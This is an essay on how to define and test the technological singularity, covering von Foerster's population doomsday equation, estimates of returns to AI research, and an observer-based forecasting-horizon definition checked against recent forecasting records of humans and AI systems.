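The best-known forecast of a finite-time divergence was about human population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that gave Friday, November 13, 2026, as doomsday. They argued that humans, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. They fitted an equation like the one above to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In the best fit, *c* was very close to 1 and the population became infinite in late 2026.

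The precision was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues also worked out how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population data of their own times: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The sizes of their errors would have differed greatly, but they would all have been predicting the same date.

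The formula did well for three decades. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, there were slightly more people than it predicted. It then failed badly, giving about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016, but the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, and the birth rate has since fallen by about half. According to Cohen, the formula failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

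Von Foerster probably didn't expect the divergence either. Time magazine reported as much when the paper came out, and *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he was suggesting society would find some way to regulate its numbers. The paper's subtitle made the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. Growth didn't continue that way, so the equation was a poor guide to the next sixty-six years even though it closely fit the earlier data.

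The failure at least shows that a definition of this kind can be tested. Demographers could check whether the population was diverging without asking who had foreseen it, and everyone who checked in November 2026 would have got the same answer.

### The threshold for a software explosion

For AI, most recent work is about whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate, which is easier to study than the date of a divergence. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work, and this counteracts the feedback. Economists summarize the balance between the two in a number called *r*, the returns to research, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

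Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and the number of computers stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. *r* is the number of further doublings in efficiency that this extra research produces. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above one, and more time if *r* is below one.

The earlier *c* can also be written in terms of *r*. In the simplest version of the model, the increasing difficulty of new ideas subtracts 1/*r* from the exponent in the growth equation and the growing AI workforce adds 1, so *c* = 1 − 1/*r*. This is above zero exactly when *r* is above one.

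*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, gives two estimates of *r*. One, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The other, from the research institute Epoch AI, ranges from 0.8 to 3.5 across several kinds of software. If the first doubling takes a year and *r* then stays the same, the simple model predicts very different futures for different values in these ranges.

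| Value of r | Where it comes from | Time for the second doubling | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range | 2.8 years | Progress slows quickly |
| 0.8 | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 14 months | Progress slows |
| 1 | The threshold | 12 months | Exponential growth |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden's central estimate | 10.7 months | Divergence after about 9 years |
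| 3.6 | Top of Davidson and Houlden's range | 7.3 months | Divergence after about 2.5 years |

Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software feedback alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent. They also consider two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which robots build more chip factories. Adding the chip-design loop raises their estimate to about 75 percent, and including all three raises it to about 90 percent. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

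The data behind the estimates are thin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that computer chess has frequent measurements of progress, which most kinds of software lack. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models, and calls for experiments instead.

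Two papers from 2026 add conditions to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines an explosion as a state in which the percentage growth rate of AI technology rises at a sustained proportional rate as the technology improves. In the growth equation above, this means *c* stays above zero. The paper divides the threshold into two requirements. AI has to become more efficient quickly enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The share of research tasks that only humans can do also has to shrink quickly enough, or those tasks will hold up the rest of the work. For example, a company could have a billion AI researchers and still see no explosion if every experiment had to wait for human approval.

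*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the threshold with recent progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so that gain would have to multiply research effort about ninefold. The paper's rough calculation puts the actual effect below the threshold. That doesn't contradict Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, which is for a time when AI does all the research, because people still do some of it today.

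Another possible bottleneck is the computing power that experiments need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a baseline estimate that more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. A second version of its model, which accounts for the growing size of the most important experiments, suggests that it can't.

So nobody yet knows on which side of the threshold AI research will fall. But if one analyst says that *r* will be 0.8 once AI does all the research and another says that it will be 1.2, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two observers with horizons of five and ten years can both be right.

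### Nordhaus's economic tests

In a paper he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus treated the singularity as a sharp acceleration of economic growth, driven by computing, and looked for signs of it in national statistics. In his model, the outcome depends mainly on how easily computers and information can replace other inputs, such as labor. If they can do so easily, cheaper computing makes the economy grow faster and faster, but otherwise growth depends on the inputs that remain scarce.

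Nordhaus worked out what signs economists should see as such an acceleration approached, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of national income going to the owners of capital instead of workers. According to Kendiukhov's summary of the 2015 results, the tests tended to show that the singularity was not near. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in 2021.

The tests don't depend on anyone's foresight failing, and any economist with the same statistics can repeat them. But they could miss a feedback loop that was well under way inside AI companies and hadn't yet affected productivity in farming or health care. The estimates of *r* concern an earlier stage of the process, so a high *r* and disappointing productivity figures could both be correct. Kendiukhov also objects that Nordhaus doesn't distinguish growth that would diverge at a definite date from growth that would accelerate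 forever without diverging.

### Whether the scale makes the singularity

Hutter poses the strongest challenge to the independence of these definitions by showing that the same progress can diverge on one scale and not on another. A perfect way to play chess exists in theory, so he gives perfect play a score of *I* = 1. If the best program's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, it stays finite. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), which ranks every program in the same order, the score is 2 at midyear, 10 when *I* is 0.9, and 1,000 when *I* is 0.999, and it becomes infinite at the end of the year.

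Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a rise of 0.001 makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent, even near the top. But the second scale also has a natural meaning. If *I* is the share of games that a program avoids losing against a perfect opponent, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of games it plays for each loss. A program that loses one game in ten and one that loses one in a thousand differ by about 0.1 on the original scale and by a factor of a hundred on the second. Both are valid ways to describe reliability, and engineers use both for machines.

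However, some changes of scale make no difference. Suppose that *x* diverges on a certain date and that a new scale always gives a higher score to a higher *x*. If the new scores have no upper limit, they diverge on the same date, so doubling *x*, squaring it or taking its logarithm doesn't change whether or when the divergence happens. If the new scores have an upper limit, the divergence disappears. In the earlier example, replacing *x* with 1 − 1/x, which reverses Hutter's conversion, turns the runaway curve into a straight line that rises by 0.05 a year and reaches 1 in year 20.

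A new scale can also create a divergence, but only by assigning infinity to a score that the original quantity reaches, as 1/(1 − I) does for perfect chess. Exponential growth stays finite at every date, so no scale that gives finite scores to finite amounts can make it diverge. Definitions that require only exponential growth are more fragile in another way, because, as Walsh points out, exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A quantity that diverges in finite time still diverges on that scale.

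Defenders of the event view have a good reply to Hutter. They can define the singularity in terms of a quantity with its own unit, such as people, chips or kilowatt-hours. Nobody would measure a population of N people as 1 − 1/N and report that it had nearly stopped growing.

Defenders of this view can also rely on the feedback threshold, which doesn't depend on how anyone scores capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates it by multiplying three effects: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise capability, and how much higher capability adds to research effort. If someone stretches the capability scale so that the same improvement in algorithms raises the score by twice as large a percentage, each percentage point adds half as much to research effort. The product stays the same, and so does whether the loop sustains itself.

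### Infinity as an idealization

Kendiukhov agrees with Hutter that physical limits rule out a true infinity, so neither expects a singularity in the strong sense. Kendiukhov keeps the strong definition because the date at which a formula diverges can indicate when a major change in the pattern of growth is due. Hutter thinks that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate a true singularity.

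The idealization matters less the further away the limits are. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could multiply the effective computing power of existing chips by about ten trillion, or about 43 doublings, before reaching its limits. In the simple model, with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the 43rd doubling would end about three weeks before the date of the divergence. If this were the only limit, the infinite version would be accurate for nearly all of the nine years.

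Delays could stop the acceleration much earlier. Davidson and colleagues say that training a leading AI model takes about three months. In the same calculation, the thirteenth doubling would have to take exactly three months, and every later one less. Unless AI also shortened training or improved models without it, the acceleration would stop after about seven years, with software roughly 4,000 times as efficient as at the start. People would surely notice such a change, but it isn't a singularity by the strong definition.

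If the divergence only stands for a change of regime, meaning a shift from one pattern of growth to another, the forecast can hardly fail. No quantity can follow a diverging curve to the end, so a different pattern always follows. World population changed its pattern too, but by slowing down, decades before the forecast date. A useful definition has to specify what kind of change counts and roughly when it must come.

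Hanson's history of economic growth suggests a definition of the singularity that doesn't require infinite growth. In his account, which Hutter quotes, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, about every 900 years afterward, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If intelligent machines caused a similar jump, the economy might double every month or even every week. Under this definition, growth within each era is ordinary exponential growth, and the singularity is the change from one rate to a much higher one.

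### Choosing what to count

Anyone who defines the singularity this way must still choose what has to grow. The philosopher David Thorstad requires a singularity hypothesis to name a quantity, to claim that its growth will accelerate, and to claim that this will lead to a break in human history. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that such growth would last long enough. His argument also shows that the choice of quantity matters, because growth over the same period can be explosive by one measure and modest by another. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he finds implausible. In chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady increases in players' ratings.

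"Accelerating" growth can also mean either that the amount added in each period rises or that the percentage growth rate rises. A quantity that doubles every two years accelerates only in the first sense. Thorstad notes that even at this pace, intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is why most authors have something faster in mind. In Bostrom's 2014 model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and diverges at 18 months.

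Even when people agree on which quantity to measure, they have to choose how fast it must grow to count. Davidson and colleagues call any exact cutoff for an intelligence explosion "fairly arbitrary" and don't set one. They would even count a case in which AI caused a single, permanent jump in the pace of progress, with no further acceleration.

Yudkowsky thinks these problems matter less than they seem to, because "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality". He mentions a proposed definition of self-improvement that makes rapid self-improvement mathematically impossible. If a program rewrote its own code for a week and could then build molecular machinery, he would conclude that the definition was wrong, not that nothing had happened. He prefers to identify intelligence loosely, as whatever lets brains play chess, invent guns and work out gravity, and to leave exact definitions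 until people understand it better.

Yudkowsky is right that the program's powers would be the same under any definition. This settles extreme cases, in which every reasonable measure would show an explosion, but not milder ones, such as an economy that grows three times as fast while its machines become cheaper but no smarter. Yudkowsky would not call that an intelligence explosion, whereas Nordhaus might call it a singularity. They would disagree only about words, and once they chose a quantity and a cutoff, any competent statistician could find out whether the event had occurred.

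The observer can still matter when someone chooses which events to count. Hutter mentions that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had warned about the selection of data in charts such as Kurzweil's. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber listed major historical events, with each interval about half as long as the one before, so that the series converged on about 2040. He suggested that the pattern might be a by-product of memory. People and societies may give roughly as much space to the last ten years as to the twenty before them, and as much again to the forty before those. If a history book has one chapter for each of these periods and one turning point in each chapter, the turning points will get closer together toward the present, even if equally important things have always happened at the same rate. A historian in 1500 could have compiled a similar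 list that converged on the sixteenth century.

Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to fit his curve by plotting fifteen lists compiled by other people and institutions. This makes such selection unlikely, but it doesn't rule out Schmidhuber's explanation, because all the compilers could share the same habit of memory. A better reply is to count something that doesn't depend on what people find memorable. Population estimates and transistor counts include unremarkable people and forgotten chips along with the famous ones. Early figures may be inaccurate, but better archaeology or record-keeping can correct them. A singularity that consists in "important" events coming ever closer together can't be corrected this way, because the choice of dates depends on what somebody considers important.

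## The view that naming the observer makes the definition objective

A middle position accepts that failed prediction always involves a predictor, but denies that this makes it a matter of opinion. The sea horizon is a good model. An observer's line of sight touches the water at a right angle to the Earth's radius, so by Pythagoras's theorem the square of the distance to the horizon is (R + h)² − R², where R is the Earth's radius and h is the height of the eye. For any ordinary height this is almost exactly 2Rh, which gives

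distance in kilometers ≈ 3.57 × √(height of the eye in meters)

if one ignores the slight bending of light in air. To see a buoy floating ten kilometers away, a sailor's eyes must be nearly eight meters above the water. Nobody's opinion changes that figure, and a sailor on deck can work out what a lookout will see without climbing the mast.

On this view, "the point past which people can no longer predict" is incomplete because it doesn't state who is predicting and with what means. A definition that states both has one answer, though that answer may be hard to find.

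I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine already relies on a reference observer. The machine must far surpass "any man however clever", so the cleverest man sets the standard, and a machine that outdoes only the average engineer doesn't qualify. Good left some details open, such as whether the man may use a computer, consult colleagues or take ten years over a problem. These details matter much more now, because a mathematician can do things with an AI system that aren't possible with a pencil.

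### Opacity and color

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used the same device in a 2009 article on computer simulation. He defined a process as epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, everything relevant to how the process works. A climate model that runs through trillions of steps is opaque to the scientist who wrote it, because nobody can follow all the steps. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know everything relevant to how it works.

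Ordinary and essential opacity are both defined relative to an agent, but only ordinary opacity can end when the agent learns something. Someone who says that nobody can know what comes after the singularity is claiming essential opacity, while the failures of today's forecasters would support only a claim of ordinary opacity. Opacity is also a failure to understand a process, not a failure to predict it, since a scientist can predict an opaque model's output by running a second copy.

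Color is an older example. Many philosophers hold that a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal light. Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for such concepts in 1989. On this view, a fire engine in a dark garage is still red, because it would look red with the lights on, and a color-blind visitor who calls it brown is mistaken. People can therefore be wrong about whether something is red, even though the definition refers to human observers.

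Such a definition has content only if it describes the normal observer independently of the property being defined. Crispin Wright pointed out that if "normal" just means "whatever it takes to get the answer right", the formula is true of every property and explains none of them. Defining the singularity as the point past which competent forecasters fail has the same problem if a competent forecaster is whoever still forecasts well, because then no such point could ever come.

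The comparison with color understates how objective a prediction horizon can be, because a forecast can be checked against whether the event happens. If normal observers in normal light all see an object as red, no further test could show that it isn't red.

### A definition in four parts

To turn this into a usable definition, one has to state four things.

1. **The reference observer.** This is a class of reasoners with stated data, time and tools, such as "fifty professional forecasters with public information, one week and no AI".
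2. **The set of questions.** Somebody must write them in advance, with clear rules for deciding the answers, and they must cover the subjects that the definition is supposed to be about.
3. **The scoring rule.** A common choice is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to something that then happens scores 0.09, or 0.49 if it doesn't.
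4. **The margin over an uninformed baseline.** The simplest baseline gives every yes-or-no question 50 percent, which always scores 0.25. The margin is how much better than that the observer must do for the forecast to count as foresight.

Let B(t, L) be the observer's average score on questions asked at date t about events L years later, and let B0(t, L) be the baseline's score on the same questions. The observer's horizon H(t) is the longest lead time up to which

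B0(t, L) − B(t, L) ≥ margin

continues to hold. The horizon date is t + H(t).

Suppose two panels each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about AI and the economy at each of six lead times. One panel works unaided and the other may use AI systems. The scores below are invented.

| Lead time | Unaided panel (invented) | AI-aided panel (invented) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
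| 2 years | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 years | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 12 years | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

With a margin of 0.02, a panel needs a score of 0.23 or lower. This is a modest requirement, since a forecaster who gave every question 65 percent and was right 65 percent of the time would meet it. If scores change evenly between the lead times in the table, the unaided panel's horizon is four years and the AI-aided panel's is ten. For forecasts made in 2026, the horizon dates are 2030 and 2036. At twelve years, the unaided panel does slightly worse than uninformed guessing, as overconfident forecasters can.

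A stricter margin of 0.05 would shorten the two horizons to 2.5 and 5 years. Anyone who reports a horizon therefore has to report the margin too.

The number of questions also matters. With 200 independent questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 0.23 by about 0.01, which is half the smaller margin. With 1,000, it would move the score by about 0.004. Questions about AI are rarely independent, because a single breakthrough can settle dozens of them at once, so a real test would need more questions than it would if they were independent.

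### Rolling horizons, walls and fog

Max More's distinction between a moving horizon and a fixed one also applies to these panels. If the AI-aided panel still sees ten years ahead in 2030, its horizon has rolled forward from 2036 to 2040. If it sees only six years ahead, its horizon is still 2036, and the panel is approaching a wall.

A singularity in Vinge's sense requires a forecasting horizon that stays at a fixed, or nearly fixed, date. Every forecaster has always had a horizon that moves forward with time, so if that were enough, every year in history would have preceded a singularity. Under the four-part definition, a singularity for a reference observer is a date that remains the observer's horizon as the observer approaches it, until no foresight remains.

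Robin Hanson rejected the wall in the 1998 debate that he organized. He saw "no sharp horizon", only vision that fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual". He also doubted a separate claim, that greater intelligence makes one mind incomprehensible to another. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list, Vinge then softened his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. Hanson found little to object to in that wording. But it concerns comprehension, so Brier scores cannot confirm or refute it.

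The original disagreement is testable, at least in principle. Suppose the same kind of panel answers the same kinds of questions in 2026 and again in 2030. If Hanson is right, accuracy depends mainly on lead time, so three-year forecasts should be about as good in 2030 as in 2026. If there is a wall in 2036, the 2026 panel should do well on events up to ten years away but the 2030 panel only on events up to six years away, because both would fail on events after 2036. An analyst could plot each panel's accuracy and check whether the two curves line up by lead time, as they should if there is fog, or by calendar date, as they should if there is a wall.

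A singularity should also make many subjects harder to predict at once. Ordinary uncertainty varies by subject, which is why eclipses are easier to predict than elections, whereas Vinge expected the coming change to throw away all the rules together.

A single survey, however large, can't distinguish the two, because a ten-year horizon in 2026 fits both. The test is also slow, because the organizers can't score a forecast about 2036 until that year. Some questions may have no answer by then. If money had gone out of use, a question about the price of oil would be void, and the organizers should count it separately from wrong forecasts. Many void questions might be the best evidence for Clemmensen's idea that prediction would become meaningless.

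### How well people have predicted AI

Forecasters have made enough predictions about AI since 2022 for a first look at their horizons. The longest-range results come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in the subjects of the questions and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

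Superforecasters and domain experts both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and domain experts 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, nearly four times the score of a 50 percent forecast (lower is better). Across the Olympiad and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and domain experts 24.6 percent.

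The same people erred in the other direction on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing at least 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 10,000. Their mistakes about AI therefore don't clearly show that AI is uniquely hard to predict.

The tournament also shows how much measured foresight depends on the baseline. Over all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Measured against either rule, they had no foresight, even two or three years ahead. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the rule of no change, but it did not beat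 trend extrapolation. Extending a trend is itself a fairly successful method of prediction, though, so a world in which nobody can beat it might be very predictable.

Forecasts made one year ahead have a much better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts on X, predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

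| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
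| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the first six measures, the median forecast was closer to the outcome than an assumption of no change, and often far closer. Two benchmark scores jumped when OpenAI's o3 model appeared around the time of the survey, but using the later scores does not change this result. Assuming no change would have worked better only for public concern. The end of 2025 was therefore well within this group's horizon for benchmarks, but apparently beyond it for public opinion.

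These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Other people with much the same public information did worse. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The newsletter's readers had predicted the score on the same benchmark almost exactly, months before Todd made his forecast. Both groups faced the same future but reasoned about it differently.

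The worst forecasts were about mathematics. A survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of the caliber of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

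### What kind of error it was

Nearly all these errors were in the same direction, which makes them easier to correct. Todd attributes his own mistakes to expecting a recent speedup to fade and misjudging how benchmark scores rise. He says that he corrected both by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterward. Forecasters at a wall could not improve this way, because their errors would have no pattern to learn from.

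The best-known scenario erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI progress month by month up to the arrival of superintelligence. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent.

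At 80 percent of the predicted pace, something the scenario placed a year ahead arrives three months late, and something it placed three years ahead arrives nine months late. Hanson's fog would produce this kind of error, which grows steadily with distance. But the people who wrote the scenario also graded it, and the result depends on what they chose to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), who had proposed the "event fog" in 1997, compares the scenario with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. He calculates that the scenario implied AI could reliably handle tasks more than 100 times as long as those it actually handled there. Both assessments could be accurate, because revenue and benchmark scores can keep roughly to a schedule while performance on messy research tasks falls far behind it.

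The closest thing to evidence of a wall came in November, when METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a multiplier that high by November below 4 percent. They all now expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

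One question is limited evidence that people who study AI full time can't see three months ahead, which would mean their horizon has become very short. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters then put the new figure into their model and made more forecasts, mostly for dates within the following two years, which fits badly with a wall. If those turn out as badly, and later ones fail at still shorter range, the case for a wall will be much stronger.

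Striking misses are also a biased sample of forecasts. People remember the Olympiad and the Millennium problem because forecasters were so wrong about them, while a correct prediction that employment would hardly change gets little attention. Most forecasters did predict that, and Todd counts it as a success. A list of questions fixed in advance, like the one in the 2025 survey, is better evidence than anecdotes, and that survey shows useful foresight one year ahead.

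Forecasts may nonetheless get worse as their subject changes. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress, often just by trusting that a straight line on a graph would continue. Their political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. As AI's course comes to depend more on governments and economies, their predictions about it should get worse, even if they remain just as good at extrapolating trends. An analyst who didn't track the types of question being asked could mistake this decline for an approaching limit on prediction.

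No group has yet run the repeated test that would distinguish fog from a wall. The 2022 tournament will supply part of it when its next questions resolve in 2030, because the same forecasters will then have scores at eight years to compare with their scores at two and three. Some of those questions will need careful handling. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, so the correct answer depends on one philosopher's judgment.

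### AI systems as observers

The AI-aided panel in the invented example could predict further ahead than the unaided one. Whether AI helps actual observers do so depends partly on how well AI systems forecast, which has changed quickly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers during training. Software generates some of the questions, called dataset questions, from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The rest, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. In 2024 human superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In April 2026 they still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

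By July that lead had gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's system ranks above them on market questions. The p-value for Cassi's system is 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 percent of the time.

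The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The institute uses statistical adjustments to compare people and machines that answered different sets of questions, and it acknowledges that these adjustments become less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes the comparison more strongly. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the people in the study worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do best when they work in teams and update often. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they can see, because the predictions of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, matched those prices almost perfectly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had beaten the price it received by more than luck could explain. Because that includes the superforecasters,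 it is a reason to doubt that the market questions reveal much about anyone's judgment.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a test that avoids the old baseline by having people and machines forecast in the same season. It reports the results in head-to-head points per question, where zero means the two sides did equally well.

| Season | Score of the top bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
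| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap far too small to be significant (p = 0.935). Human professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everybody separately. But parity with a team of ten professionals seems well supported, and it doesn't depend on ForecastBench's disputed baseline.

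Both competitions test short-range forecasts, where a panel's foresight is best, so they provide little evidence about forecasts years ahead. A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and Metaculus resolves its tournament questions within months.

AI forecasters, like human ones, also predict AI progress poorly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI's solution came out within months. So far, there is little sign that consulting an AI helps anyone predict further ahead about AI progress, the subject that matters most to a singularity.

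Other research studies how well people can predict the behavior of existing AI systems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, proposes measuring how well people or programs can anticipate whether an AI system will be correct or safe on a given task before it attempts the task. The task varies, while the lead time stays practically zero. In 2024 several of the same researchers reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily trained language models got more answers right overall but still failed on some tasks that people considered easy, so users couldn't identify a range of easy tasks on which the models never erred. This limits prediction across levels of task difficulty, but it gives no reason to expect foresight to end on a particular date.

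### Whether the choice of observer is arbitrary

Critics can object that the definition only moves the relativity to the choice of reference observer. A panel of schoolchildren would reach its singularity long before a panel of AI researchers would. If nothing constrains the choice, anyone can pick an observer that gives the date they want.

The choice of observer is a convention, but what follows from that choice is a matter of fact. Lawmakers in different countries set different blood-alcohol limits for drivers, but a laboratory can still establish whether a certain driver was over the limit on a certain night. Some conventions also suit a purpose better than others. A government that wants to know how far ahead it can plan should choose the best panel it could consult, with the information it could get. Good's phrase suggests the strongest humans available, which suits a claim about what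 humans can foresee.

A panel with access to AI laboratories is also a different observer from a panel without it, even if their members reason equally well. Employees of AI companies know about models that the public won't see for months, and Todd finds that the companies' leaders predicted recent progress better than most outsiders, though a little too optimistically. To find out how much reasoning ability alone contributes to their predictions, an experimenter would have to give both panels the same data and the same time.

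Calculating the horizon for many observers would also show how much the choice of observer matters. If schoolchildren, superforecasters and AI-aided researchers all lost their foresight in about the same year, it would hardly matter whom the definition named. If their horizon dates were scattered over decades, no single date would deserve the name "the singularity". The objection is serious only if the dates are scattered, and in that case it is a good reason to talk about horizons instead.

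### Observers who keep changing

People now forecast with AI systems that improve every few months, so "professional forecasters with the best available tools" will describe a different observer in 2030 than it does in 2026. If the horizon moves between those years, it might be because the world became more predictable or because the forecasters got better tools.

Philosophers have faced the same problem with color. If everyone's eyes changed so that ripe tomatoes looked gray, would tomatoes have stopped being red? Those who want to say no define red by how things look to observers as they actually are now, so tomatoes would still count as red after the change. Others let the standard change with people's eyesight and accept that tomatoes would no longer be red.

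The observer can be fixed or renewed. Using a fixed observer, such as forecasters with the tools of December 2026, shows whether the world is becoming harder to predict. Using a renewed observer, who gets the best tools of each year, shows whether improvements in foresight are keeping up with any increase in that difficulty. Altman's remark that people will get smarter assumes a renewed observer, and his proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people would need to specify which observer applies.

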